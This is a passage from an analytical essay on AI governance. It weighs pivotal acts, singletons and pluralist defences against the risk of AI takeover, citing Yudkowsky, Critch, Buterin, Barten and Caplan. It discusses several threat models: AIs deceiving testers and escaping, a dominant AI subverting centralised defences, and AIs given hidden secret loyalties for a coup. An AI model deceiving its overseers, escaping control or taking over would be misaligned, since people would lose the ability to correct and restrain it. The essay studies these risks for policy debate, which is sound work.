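Yudkowsky saw this problem. When a commenter proposed dropping a nuclear weapon on every chip factory, he answered that this would be big but not pivotal, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation. Better algorithms might also let them build AGI on older machines. For melting GPUs to count as pivotal, the tiny machines would have to keep anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, which would stop AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock".

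The act therefore includes its own enforcement, and somebody has to control the unlock. Enforcement is also likely to grow. Other participants pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and that engineers would study the machines and design chips to fool them. A defender of the idea agreed that further moves might be necessary, but said that whoever had come this far could make them.

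Whoever can do all that is close to being a singleton. They would certainly have the first of the two powers in Bostrom's definition, the ability to block any rival AI. They would not necessarily have the second, control over taxes and territory, but they could probably take it if they wanted it. Yudkowsky noted that it would probably not be much harder to make the machines melt other things, or to threaten to. Christiano concluded that the force needed to restrict computers would also let its owner dictate a new world order, and that existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence.

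The best reply is that the delay may not have to be permanent. In the discussion of Arnold's post, a commenter argued that holding AGI back for a few years counts as pivotal if there is a second plan that makes good use of the time. If that plan will work as long as humanity survives for six years, then "6 years suffices", and the controls can end. Arnold agreed, and said the people he had heard proposing a delay had usually not thought about what came next.

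The same commenter still preferred a delay that could last as long as necessary, because predictions that someone will do something very new within a set number of years often fail. This is sensible caution about research, but it removes much of the political reassurance. If the second plan isn't ready in the sixth year, whoever controls the chips will alone decide whether to let the race resume or extend the ban, and they will have good reasons to extend it. A limited delay avoids a singleton only if someone else can end it, or if it ends automatically and its makers can't restart it.

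Some acts might avoid the problem by leaving rivals alone. One defender had in mind using AGI to run human minds on computers quickly, and letting those people finish the alignment work. This doesn't require attacking anyone's property, but if a rival is about to finish a dangerous AI first, those people would have to stop the rival or persuade it to wait.

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares (2022) made the moral case for handing power back. He agreed that a small group must not decide how the future goes, and asked readers to imagine the ancient Romans fixing their morals in place for all time. He argued that the group should end the emergency, then pass the larger decisions to a healthy process that leaves room for moral progress. He expected the group to do so, partly because anyone competent enough to solve alignment would probably also see the danger of ruling,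 and partly because the serious alignment researchers he knew were already trying to avoid that danger.

Soares shows that performing a pivotal act doesn't commit anyone to permanent rule. But he bases his trust on the character of alignment researchers, who may not be the ones in control. If a government seizes the AGI, as the participant in the 2021 discussion expected, the researchers' good intentions will matter very little.

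### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to the intention to carry out a pivotal act as well as to the act itself. He reported hearing dozens of people argue that the first group with a safe AGI should use it to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects. Many were joking, but at least a dozen were not. Critch accepted that AGI could cause extinction, and that one of the other projects would probably cause it if the world let them continue after the first safe one. But he denied that the first group should therefore attack the rest.

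A laboratory planning a pivotal act has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expected these people to find it hard to cooperate with other institutions in good faith. As the staff grew, they would also suspect newcomers of disloyalty to the plan. If they got a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves, and might do something rash.

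Rivals would hear of the plan too, if only from staff who changed jobs. They would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, which would give them more reason to build powerful AI first. *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, a post on the EA Forum, explores this effect with a simple model of two equally capable developers, although its author did not check the calculations carefully.

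The threat that a winning laboratory will destroy its rival's computers can make it sensible to race, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two equal laboratories are both being careful. Each has an even chance of finishing first, and there is a 10% chance that the winner's AI kills everyone. If one of them races, its chance of finishing first rises to 75%, but the chance of disaster rises to 30%. Count winning as 1 and disaster as 0. If the loser can stay in business, an outcome worth 0.8, being careful has an expected value of 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.81, and racing about 0.67. If the winner will destroy the loser's computers, so that losing is worth nothing, being careful is worth 0.45 and racing about 0.53. A laboratory that values its rival's survival would behave differently, but the threat makes racing relatively more attractive whatever the numbers.

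Critch wanted humanity to develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet, but he objected to AGI laboratories planning to build and use those methods. A company on its way to AGI would probably develop other surprising abilities first, and could show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help regulate AI, so the company would not have to do everything by itself at the last minute.

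Several readers thought he had mistaken pessimism for a fallacy. One objected that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." This reader wrote that people who favour a pivotal act imagine a world in which they are worried and most powerful institutions are not, and that telling them the job belongs to the United Nations does not help if they can't persuade it to care.

Christiano agreed that a policy strong enough to stop dangerous AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he put its chances well above Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chance of survival. A pivotal act is also very unlikely to work, since it requires someone to solve alignment quickly, evade or defeat governments, and then use the power well. Anyone who rejects regulation as hopeless has to show that a pivotal act is more likely to succeed.

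### A process instead of an act

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed an alternative he called a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of the large change of direction that humanity might still need. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices emits electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the devices and installed them in their own territories. Although he did not predict that a process would succeed, he thought it would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would look as if they were about to seize control.

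Yudkowsky asked what it would involve in practice. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world. He asked what violence they would use against countries that refused, and how anyone could be sure that the resulting "world dictatorship" would stay friendly. He had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, because "it's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague."

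The commenters who tried to work out the engineering mostly strengthened his point. One with a background in secure hardware sketched a cluster of machines that would inspect internet traffic and send warnings to an isolated supervisor, with people reviewing each warning before anyone acted. But nobody could say what a rogue AI looks like from the outside, so engineers would have to trade off shutting down innocent computers against missing the AI. They could keep improving the detector, but each update would give an attacker another way into the system. Someone also asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia.

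Bensinger defended keeping single acts among the options. He feared that flaws would be harder to see in plans with many steps and participants, and that committees would slow down the most careful projects while reckless ones carried on. He also argued that a laboratory that gives up on pivotal acts might become less dangerous itself without making the world any safer. Similarly, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators reduced the harm from faulty tests by restricting testing, but the lack of tests did much more harm.

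Yudkowsky's reply shows that a process strong enough to stop rogue AI needs close monitoring and, in the end, force. Spreading the work among many institutions doesn't remove either need. But he assumed that whoever ran the system would be a dictatorship, which Critch disputes. If each state disables rogue AI only within its own borders, no one rules the world. If a state refuses, the others must either accept a gap in the system or send force across a border, which they could do as an alliance whose members might restrain one another. This is still dangerous, but it differs from one laboratory having an AGI that no one can resist. Critch has shown that planning a pivotal act does harm even if no one performs it, but not that states would build his alternative in time.

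### Later versions

People have since tried to separate the idea from conquest. In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023), Johannes C. Mayer complained that many readers took a pivotal act to mean using AGI to take over the world. He proposed a pivotal act, "omniscient ML researchers", that would not need a monolithic control structure.

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns the public about AI, went further after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. Some people had taken the model's disappointing reception as a sign that superintelligence might come from a sudden leap by a single system. Barten argued that if it did, destroying or altering chips would not be enough. People who did not understand the reason would want to build new ones and would eventually rebel, so the AI would have to suppress humanity forever. He instead proposed a "gentle foom"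 ("foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very fast). A safe AI would show what it could do without hurting anyone, explain the danger and the case for regulation, and then switch itself off, leaving the choice to humanity.

This would leave no ruler behind, but only laws passed in time could stop the next developer. By Arbital's definition, it is pivotal only if the warning drastically improves the odds. An AI far more persuasive than any person could also easily go from informing the public to manipulating it, and Critch had counted AI-generated media campaigns to shut down competitors among the forcible methods he opposed.

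MIRI has since campaigned for a treaty to halt development. In his 2026 reassessment, lc returned to Christiano's view that AI could help in many ways without any one decisive act, and added that it might improve people's ability to reason and coordinate. A commenter objected that many of these benefits would cancel out. lc also observed that the sharp leap in ability Yudkowsky expected had not happened, although companies were already using AI heavily in their own research. If progress stays gradual and rivals stay close together, perhaps no group will ever have the large lead that a pivotal act requires. But lc wrote this when GPT-5.4 was current, and much stronger models have appeared since. Another commenter warned that danger can arrive suddenly even when ability rises steadily, because one more small improvement may be enough for a model to deceive its testers and escape.

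## The argument from takeover risk to central control, premise by premise

Bostrom's case for a singleton and Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act rely on much the same reasoning, which comes down to five premises:

1. People can build misaligned AIs that are able to take over the world.
2. One such AI is enough for disaster, because nobody else could stop it.
3. Unless someone has worldwide control, somebody will eventually build one.
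4. Only an actor with worldwide control can prevent that.
5. Such an actor is less dangerous than the takeover it prevents.

The conclusion is that someone should create such an actor or perform a pivotal act. The two remedies belong together because a pivotal act needs worldwide reach, even if whoever performs it gives up power afterwards. Bostrom does not commit to every step of the argument, since he leaves open whether the controller would be the lesser danger.

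The first three premises imply that a world without a controller will eventually suffer a takeover. The fourth is that only a controller can prevent this, and the fifth is that the benefits of having one outweigh the drawbacks.

### What a pluralist has to deny

Pluralists accept the first premise because they take takeover risk seriously. To reject the conclusion, they must reject at least one of the other four premises, and what they need to show depends on which premises they reject.

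People who accept takeover risk but reject central control could deny that one misaligned AI is enough for a takeover, but then they have to explain how the rest of the world would contain it or survive its attacks. If they deny that anybody will build one, they need something that will permanently stop every company, army and hobbyist from doing so, even as computers get cheaper. If they accept both premises but deny that only a worldwide controller can help, they have to describe a weaker arrangement that would work, such as a treaty.

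Any of these claims, if true, would make a takeover less likely than the argument implies, but showing that a world controller would be dangerous would not. If a critic proves that any government strong enough to stop all dangerous AI would probably become a tyranny, the critic has refuted the fifth premise but not the first four. Rejecting such a government may be the right choice, but the first four premises still imply that without one, somebody will build an AI that nobody can stop.

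The refusal can be reasonable, for example, if someone thinks a permanent tyranny is worse than extinction, or so much more likely that risking an AI takeover is better. But this person is accepting the risk of takeover, and shouldn't describe the decision as a way of reducing it.

But if a treaty or good defences would be enough, pluralists don't need to prove that a world government would turn tyrannical, because even a small chance of tyranny would be a good reason to avoid an unnecessary remedy.

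### One safe AI and many unsafe ones

The premise that somebody will eventually build a dangerous AI is awkward for people who work on alignment because, as Yudkowsky argued, building one safe AI doesn't stop others from building unsafe ones. In *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023), published two years before he proposed the "gentle foom", Otto Barten concluded that people who want to prevent extinction should put regulation first.

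A pivotal act would deal with the unsafe AIs, but Barten saw no sign that any leading laboratory or government was planning one. They were instead discussing rules to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. He pointed out that the world would need those rules even after someone solved alignment, because careless or malicious people could run a superintelligence without the safety measures. Rules that can keep advanced AI from almost everyone can also keep it from the leading laboratories, which would amount to a pause. If the rules held as long as necessary, humanity could survive without ever solving alignment. People might still want an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases or make them rich, but Barten would leave that to industry, which would have to prove that the results were safe.

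Applying the rules to everyone, rather than almost everyone, is harder than he makes it look. The leading laboratories and their governments have good reason to enforce rules against outsiders but much less reason to enforce them against themselves. Alignment also matters more to his plan than he acknowledges. If nobody ever solves it, the rules have to last forever, which requires a much stronger enforcer than keeping them in place for twenty years.

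Barten saw three ways to stop later dangerous AIs as well as the first: a pivotal act, lasting regulation, or defence so much easier than attack that aligned AIs can hold off unaligned ones indefinitely. He thought all three were difficult, but he expected attack to beat defence and considered good regulation more likely than a successful pivotal act. However, he defined regulation as anything able to limit any actor's access to advanced AI for any period, which covers both a treaty among equals and a world state. One can therefore accept his whole argument without deciding whether enforcing the rules requires a worldwide controller.

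One commenter thought that reliably preventing unauthorised AI for centuries would take something close to a world state. They argued that such a system would have to be more stable than any state in history, and could lock in a bad society even without AGI. Barten replied that people would keep their democracies and freedom of expression, and only some industries and researchers would have to give anything up. The commenter still could not see how to design an institution that could stop unaligned AI indefinitely but could not be used to silence dissidents.

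### Weakest links and best shots

Barten assumes that everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. If twenty villages each build one stretch of a sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. In a best-shot problem, by contrast, the most successful effort determines the result for everyone. If twenty laboratories look for a vaccine, one success is enough, and the others lose only time and money.

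If one misaligned AI is enough for disaster, takeover is a weakest-link problem. In that case, another careful developer adds nothing to safety and is one more place where something could go wrong. The most useful thing anyone can do is find the least careful developers and either stop them or make them more careful. Weakest-link problems favour central control because someone has to be able to reach all of these developers, wherever they are. If takeover is instead a best-shot problem, safety depends on at least one well-run project producing a strong aligned AI in time, and more good projects make that more likely. Buterin's 2016 advice that many teams should work redundantly suits a best-shot problem much better than a weakest-link one.

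In the discussion of Barten's post, another commenter argued that an aligned AI could protect everyone from misaligned AIs that came later. An AI aligned well enough to run industry and security forces could build a huge industrial base from unclaimed resources in space. A misaligned AI introduced afterwards might catch up in technology, but it would still be hopelessly short of resources. The richer side could search for software flaws much more thoroughly, and it could block engineered diseases with barriers, detectors and sterilisation. If a discovery would let a small group destroy a large civilisation, the large civilisation would probably find it first and could ban it.

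Barten doubted that people would allow this. He thought most would find such an industrial base frightening even if experts assured them it was aligned, and that an AI aligned with them would have to respect their fear. He also noted that an AI might become able to take over the world before any AI could build much in space.

The commenter conceded in the reply to Barten that growth this fast could also let its owner safely disarm rival countries, unless they matched it, stopped it or made a deal. That concession matters more for pluralists, because the best shot would then have given someone a decisive strategic advantage. A single aligned AI might well protect the world from later ones, but it would do so by becoming strong enough to rule. Pluralists can't count that as a success unless several such AIs grow together.

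Most defences combine the two kinds of problem. When one researcher finds a flaw in a widely used program, everyone can have the repair, but each hospital and power company still has to install it. A hospital that fails to install it endangers everybody only if an intruder can use that hospital to reach other systems, such as the power grid and then the army. Takeover is a weakest-link problem to the extent that control of one badly defended place leads to control of the rest, and engineers can change how easily control spreads.

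They may not be able to change it in every case. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, asks whether science will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that a small group with ordinary education and resources could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. The idea is close to Bostrom's black ball, but Nielsen puts more weight on circumstances. A germ that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune. Long-range nuclear missiles would be less dangerous if an effective shield had been invented first. In such cases the danger depends on the order of invention, and building defences early could remove it.

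Nielsen also considers "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people had built. One example would be a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, though he thinks this is implausible. Another, which he takes more seriously, is a microscopic machine that is easy to make and copies itself out of control. The only protection against a dominant recipe would be to keep people from developing it, so the pluralist would have to show that this is possible without a single controller.

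He adds that the danger comes from the power a superintelligence confers, whether or not it obeys. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to obtain weapons that would kill nearly everyone. An aligned AI that served such a cult would be as bad as a misaligned one. This widens the first premise and makes the third more likely, because people might still cause a disaster even if alignment were solved.

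### Where Buterin's objections fall

Buterin has disputed different premises at different times. In 2023, he used his polls and his warning about permanent tyranny to dispute the claim that a controller would be the lesser danger.

Buterin conceded a good deal on the other premises. He said that only a world government could keep small teams from eventually creating a superintelligent AI, which comes close to granting that somebody will build a misaligned one. The AI he describes might turn out to be aligned, but if small teams everywhere can build superintelligence, only one of the many results has to be misaligned. He also said that no combination of "humans using tools with their hands" could hold its own against such an AI, which nearly grants that one misaligned AI is enough for a takeover. He proposed joining human minds with machines so that people would no longer be limited to hand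 tools. The essay makes a strong objection to central control, but its answer to takeover depends almost entirely on that proposal.

In his January 2025 follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin recognised that objecting to a central controller does not address the risk. The criticism of his earlier essay that he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who told him that if AGI was three years away and superintelligence another three, there would not be time to build all his defences, so someone also had to slow down the dangerous work. He made a similar complaint about allies who want to decentralise AI but neglect defence. They might avoid a world dictatorship, he wrote, but wherever attack is easier than defence there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and staying in power permanently.

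As alternatives to a worldwide controller, the same essay offers legal liability for the harm that AI does and a soft pause that would cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Buterin calls both "temporary stopgaps", because he expects that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will probably be able to do about five years later. If he is right, inspectors would need to watch laptops as well as large data centres roughly five years after the first dangerous AI. He also thinks attempts to hold technology back can't work forever in a free world, because whoever cheats most gets ahead. Both points support the premise that somebody will eventually build a dangerous AI. On this view, a pause is useful only if people spend the time on something that will still protect them when almost anyone can build such an AI.

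Six months later Buterin argued that defence could do this. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) discusses a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. He argued that people can reduce the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else by improving protection against disease, hacking and manipulation. He described both his arguments and the scenario as speculative.

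Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a LessWrong discussion, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, that Buterin had only criticised particular methods of killing people, and that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can think of. Nielsen describes the underlying difficulty. If people can already describe a route to disaster in detail, discovering it did not take superhuman intelligence. This makes it hard to prove that one misaligned AI would be enough to cause a disaster. It is also hard to disprove, because defences against every known method may not stop an unknown one. This objection applies less to defences that work without knowing the attacker's plan, such as cleaner air in every building, than to a vaccine against one known germ. But cleaner air doesn't help against an attack that doesn't travel through the air.

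Other defenders of the premise appeal to the size of the technological gap. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, argued that technologies people can hardly imagine now would probably give whoever had them a decisive advantage over everyone else. The host compared this to a group with guns fighting a group with swords. The group with swords loses only because nobody on its side has a gun, but Buterin expects the second-strongest AI to be on the defenders' side and not far behind the strongest.

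Whether defence is realistic depends partly on what people decide to do. Buterin writes that it is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". A race to give one careful project an unbeatable lead would create that kind of world, and if the project's AI were then misaligned, nobody could stop it. People who act on the central-control argument therefore help make its second premise true. If pluralists instead spread powerful AI widely to keep the defenders strong, they also give more people the chance to build a dangerous one. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin tries to limit this risk by supporting a slower approach to superintelligence along with wider access. He says that releasing a model openly does not make it good to speed up the most advanced AI.

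### An illustration in numbers

People can accept or reject each premise to a degree, and simple arithmetic shows how much the degree matters. All the figures here are invented for illustration.

If a world with no controller has a 1% chance of a successful takeover each year, the chance of a takeover within fifty years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. If better defences defeat nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the yearly risk falls to 0.1% and the fifty-year risk to 4.9%.

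A controller might prevent takeover completely but have a one-time 20% chance of going catastrophically wrong when it comes to power. A yearly takeover risk of about 0.45% adds up to the same risk over 50 years, since 0.9955⁵⁰ is about 0.8. The controller is safer only if the yearly risk without it is higher than that. If that risk starts at 1%, defences need to defeat only a little more than half of takeover attempts to make the world safer without a controller.

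The number of developers can reverse this result. If fifty independent developers each have a 0.5% chance per year of producing an AI that takes over, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22% per year.

| Assumption | Risk in one year | Risk over fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% yearly risk, no new defences | 1% | 39.5% |
| 1% yearly risk, defences defeat nine attempts in ten | 0.1% | 4.9% |
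| Fifty developers at 0.5% each, no new defences | 22% | over 99.9% |
| Fifty developers at 0.5% each, defences defeat nine attempts in ten | 2.5% | 71% |
| Controller with a one-off 20% risk | does not apply | 20% |

With fifty developers, defences would have to defeat more than 98% of attacks to match the controller's level of safety. A pluralist who relies on defence alone therefore needs to know both how many people will be able to build a dangerous AI and how good the defences are. Halving the number of developers helps about as much as halving the share of attacks that get through, so slowing the spread of the most dangerous AI can partly substitute for strengthening defence, and vice versa.

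The model treats the developers' failures as independent, but real developers copy one another's methods. If all fifty used the same flawed method and always failed together, the chance of a failure in any year would be only 0.5%. But that failure would include every AI that might have defended people, so defences that depended on those AIs would help very little.

The rates would also change over time. If defences improved fast enough to halve a 1% yearly risk every five years, the total risk over fifty years would be about 7%. If cheaper computers instead doubled the yearly risk every ten years, the total would be about 99%. Buterin gives reasons to expect both kinds of change, since he believes defence will improve quickly and laptops will soon match today's supercomputers. Nobody has measured either trend well enough to say which would have the larger effect.

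A controller also might not last. One that collapsed after ten years would leave forty years at the original 1% yearly risk, for a total risk of about 46%, which is worse than never having had a controller. It would have to last about 22 years to prevent as much danger as it brought. A shorter period could still be worthwhile if people used it to reduce the yearly risk. The danger from the controller may also be spread over time, since a good first ruler can have a bad successor. A controller with a 1% chance of going wrong each year would be no safer than the undefended world it replaced.

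Finally, the model treats every catastrophe as equally bad. If a controller that goes wrong is half as bad as a takeover, a 20% risk of it is equivalent to a 10% risk of takeover, and the break-even yearly takeover risk falls from 0.45% to about 0.21%. For someone who thinks a world tyranny would be worse than extinction, the break-even risk is above 0.45%. A tyranny leaves survivors, and in the past they or their descendants have usually outlived it, so how bad a world tyranny would be depends largely on whether people could ever end it.

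## Why a single controller may itself be the danger

Most past tyrannies ended or grew milder, and whether a world tyranny would do the same depends on whether the same causes would still apply. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the typical causes. A world controller would have no foreign power to lose a war against, and AI might also help it overcome resistance and manage succession.

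### What used to limit despots

Buterin begins with a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". An emperor couldn't watch all of a vast country, so he relied on local officials who carried out his orders loosely. This let local strongmen rob people without interference, but it also limited the harm a bad emperor could do and gave his opponents somewhere to hide and regroup. In the twentieth century, modern transport made distance matter less, which Buterin thinks helped cause the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. AI could also make a ruler's limited attention matter less, because software can watch every camera and read every message.

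He described an early version of this to 80,000 Hours. The Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, use cameras and facial recognition to identify the participants and leaders, and knock on their doors at two in the morning days or weeks later.

A despot also needs people who obey. Buterin credits humans in the chain of command with preventing nuclear wars, allowing the Berlin Wall to open and saving lives during the Holocaust. Robot soldiers might never refuse an order. In 2023 OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees. Buterin feared that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, keep a whole country under its control.

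The economist Bryan Caplan thinks surveillance matters less than this suggests. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argues that the worst regimes of the twentieth century were already secure against their own subjects. Stalin and Mao starved millions of people to death and still ruled until they died. Reforms came later, when conditions were comparatively good, because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping effectively returned farming to private hands, and Gorbachev began reforms that ended with the break-up of the Soviet Union.

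Caplan attributes the successors' change of heart mainly to the existence of freer countries. Senior officials were the people most likely to travel, and they could see that foreigners were richer and happier. A regime could shut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it couldn't borrow ideas and would fall further behind, until its neighbours could remove it at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian world government wouldn't face this dilemma, because its officials would have nothing to compare it with and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone.

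Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. Nearly all the risk in these figures therefore comes from unification. If those two futures were the only possible ones, the overall 5% would imply about a one-in-five chance that the world ends up under one government. He offered the numbers as guesses to make disagreements clearer, and nobody has data that could test them.

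### How AI could make a tyranny permanent

Lock-in is a state of the world that can no longer be undone. Caplan suggested it could come from brain scans that expose secret sceptics in the ruling party, genetic engineering for obedience, or medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely. AI offers a more direct method. A ruler could give the work of the party, the police and the army to AIs, which don't age and needn't lose faith in the regime when they see that other countries are richer. Engineers could keep a master copy, compare every working copy with it and delete any that had changed. The AIs could go on enforcing the ruler's wishes after the ruler died, so no reformer could take power by succession.

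A dictator can use AIs to preserve a regime for a thousand years only if the AIs reliably do what the dictator wants. A dictator who can't solve alignment may well lose control to them instead. Permanent human tyranny is therefore mainly a danger if alignment goes fairly well, and the easier someone thinks alignment is, the more reason they have to fear such tyranny.

The same technology would also make it easier to seize power. Plotters ordinarily need many soldiers and officials to go along with a coup, but a small group could use AI to do without most of them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains two ways that merging AI companies into one project would help such a group. The project could keep its best systems to itself, because no competitors would force it to sell them. Its staff could also more easily give the AIs secret loyalties, meaning hidden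 instructions to later serve a particular person, because fewer outside experts would be able to discover them.

### Could a world government stay free?

A singleton could be a democracy, and Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic one might protect against totalitarian world government better than today's collection of states does. Caplan agreed that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but he worried that it would have at least a modest chance of later turning totalitarian, with no free country left outside it.

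He expected it to grow by small, reasonable steps. For example, a world environmental agency with enough power to do its job would end up making many of the decisions that national governments now make. An agency able to find and stop every dangerous AI project could grow in the same way.

Other countries are useful even when no one needs rescuing, because governments that compete for people and capital have a reason to treat their citizens well. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to world government because people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet".

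Internal checks could replace some of this. If one body trained the AIs, another inspected them and a third had to agree before anyone used them against people, a would-be dictator would have to capture all three. AIs could also strengthen a constitution, since an AI police officer that will only act on a court's order can't be bribed or frightened into acting without one. But someone has to be able to retrain these AIs to correct errors or reflect changes in the law, and anyone who can do that secretly can remove the requirement for a court order.

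Forethought considered several limits on a single Western project. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, publish its own assessments of what the models can do, and accept a ban on lobbying or investing in the media. These limits would help, but they would depend on the project choosing to keep them, whereas competition forces a company to sell good products to survive. Forethought had seen no plan that was nearly robust enough, and asked what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

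Having several independent powers isn't enough to prevent tyranny either. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three totalitarian states divide the Earth and fight a perpetual war. Caplan thinks this arrangement could be much more stable than the tyrannies of the twentieth century, because every country is equally miserable, so no official learns of anything better, and the enemy abroad keeps up enthusiasm at home. It could still fail if one state broke up and one of the pieces became free and made the others look bad. Pluralists who rely on Caplan's argument therefore need at least some of the independent powers to be free societies, since two or three AI-equipped dictatorships would offer almost no protection against lasting tyranny.

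Another reply is that even a very bad government is better than extinction. Caplan reports that three-quarters of Cambodians survived three years under the Khmer Rouge, the deadliest totalitarian regime in proportion to population, although he suspects that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. He concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action, but his main answer is that such dangers usually turn out to be exaggerated. He wrote for Econlib (2008) that of all the catastrophes in the book, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause.

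Someone who takes AI takeover seriously can't give that answer. Rob Wiblin, for instance, ranked rogue AI as his greatest worry when he interviewed Buterin, with AI-enabled totalitarianism not far behind. For someone with that ranking, the choice depends on probabilities. The reply also assumes that the controller would prevent extinction.

### A single point of failure

Buterin has come to doubt this assumption. In *My response to AI 2027*, he objects to the plan of building one dominant AI, making sure it is aligned and helping it win. He sees a "pretty high risk" that this would make people less safe, because nobody could oppose the dominant AI if it later became misaligned.

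A single controller could be dangerous even if it means well. Suppose a well-meaning government builds a superintelligence, uses it to stop all other dangerous projects, and gives it the sensors, drones and access to computer systems this requires. If the AI's goals are slightly wrong, it no longer has to defeat rival AIs, break into foreign armies or build weapons in secret, because its makers have already given it most of what it needs for a takeover. Buterin warns that a powerful AI could easily subvert defences run from the top and use them for attack. He also expects political pressure to tie the dominant AI closely to the military, which would make many alignment methods less likely to work.

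A coup would increase the risk of AI takeover. People who use AIs to seize a country have to trust those AIs with weapons, and they will want to get rid of the inspectors and rival laboratories that might have noticed problems with the AIs. If the AIs have goals of their own, they may end up with the power the plotters seized.

The objection that a controller would be a single point of failure is the only one that bears directly on AI takeover. The prospect of tyranny does not change the risk of takeover, and competition to become the controller affects it only indirectly, by making developers hurry. The single point of failure would remain even if the controller came to power peacefully, with everyone's consent and the best intentions. If this objection is right, a controller meant to reduce the risk of takeover would increase it.

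How much it raises that risk depends on what other powers could have done. Suppose again that five independent projects each have a one-in-ten chance of producing a misaligned AI. If every such AI takes over, the risk is about 41% with five projects and 10% with one, so centralising is much safer. Now suppose that with five projects, the rest of the world stops a misaligned AI four times out of five. Their combined risk falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or just under 10%, slightly less than the risk from the single project, whose AI nobody can stop.

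The best reply is that a project without competitors could be far more careful. If it used its extra time to cut its own chance of failure from 10% to 2%, the other four projects and everyone else would have to stop about 24 out of 25 misaligned AIs to match that. Buterin acknowledged a related advantage when he set out the case for centralised AI in the 2024 interview, which is that people would be able to press a kill switch if they ever needed to. With many owners in many countries, one owner may refuse. But a kill switch is useful only while the AI can't stop people from reaching it, and a controller strong enough to disarm states is also likely to be strong enough to stop them.

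How strongly this objection applies depends on whether the controller uses superintelligence. A world body that bans everyone, including itself, from building superintelligence has none that could turn on it, so the objection applies only weakly. Even so, the body's network for monitoring computers would be a valuable target for any AI that someone built illegally. The objection applies fully to plans in which a superintelligence enforces the peace, such as a consortium that builds the only one in the world. An institution that starts with a ban might also end up using superintelligence, because officials struggling to police every computer on Earth will be tempted to use an AI that can do it for them.

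The careful project also has to stay aligned for as long as it rules. In *AI 2027*, the scenario Buterin was answering, things go well only if the United States slows down at a critical moment to make its leading AI's thinking readable to humans. He pointed out that even if this succeeds, humanity's survival still depends on the alignment of one superintelligent mind, and that nobody has explained how people would get out of that position. A plan for ending the controller's monopoly would partly answer this, but the handover would have to happen while people could still insist on it.

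### Competing to be the controller

One reason to want a controller, Bostrom argued, is that it would end the race to build superintelligence. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin, Wiblin suggested that countries might also feel less pressure to put AI into every part of their armed forces.

Planning for a single controller creates danger before the controller exists. A plan to use the first superintelligence to stop all the others makes losing the race much worse, as Critch argued of pivotal acts. It also gives states that expect to lose a reason for sabotage or war. In the fatal ending of *AI 2027*, the United States cuts corners on safety because it cares so much about beating China. Buterin concludes that if hegemony is a source of risk, well-meaning people should be much more reluctant to join a leading laboratory to help it win.

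Defenders of central control can answer that the incentive to race exists whether or not anyone plans to take control. If superintelligence gives its first owner command of the world, a promise not to use that power won't reassure rivals, who can't verify it. This is a good answer to the claim that plans for a controller create the race, but those plans could still make it worse. A government that publicly intends to disarm its competitors gives them a reason to hurry even if they doubt that superintelligence will be so powerful.

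A controller that included the rivals from the start would avoid much of the problem, since nobody would be racing to escape exclusion. The United States and China would have to share it, but Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over a project that might become a world government. A coalition of democracies is less likely to become a tyranny, but it leaves out China, which has the strongest reason to race against it, and nobody has found a membership that solves both problems.

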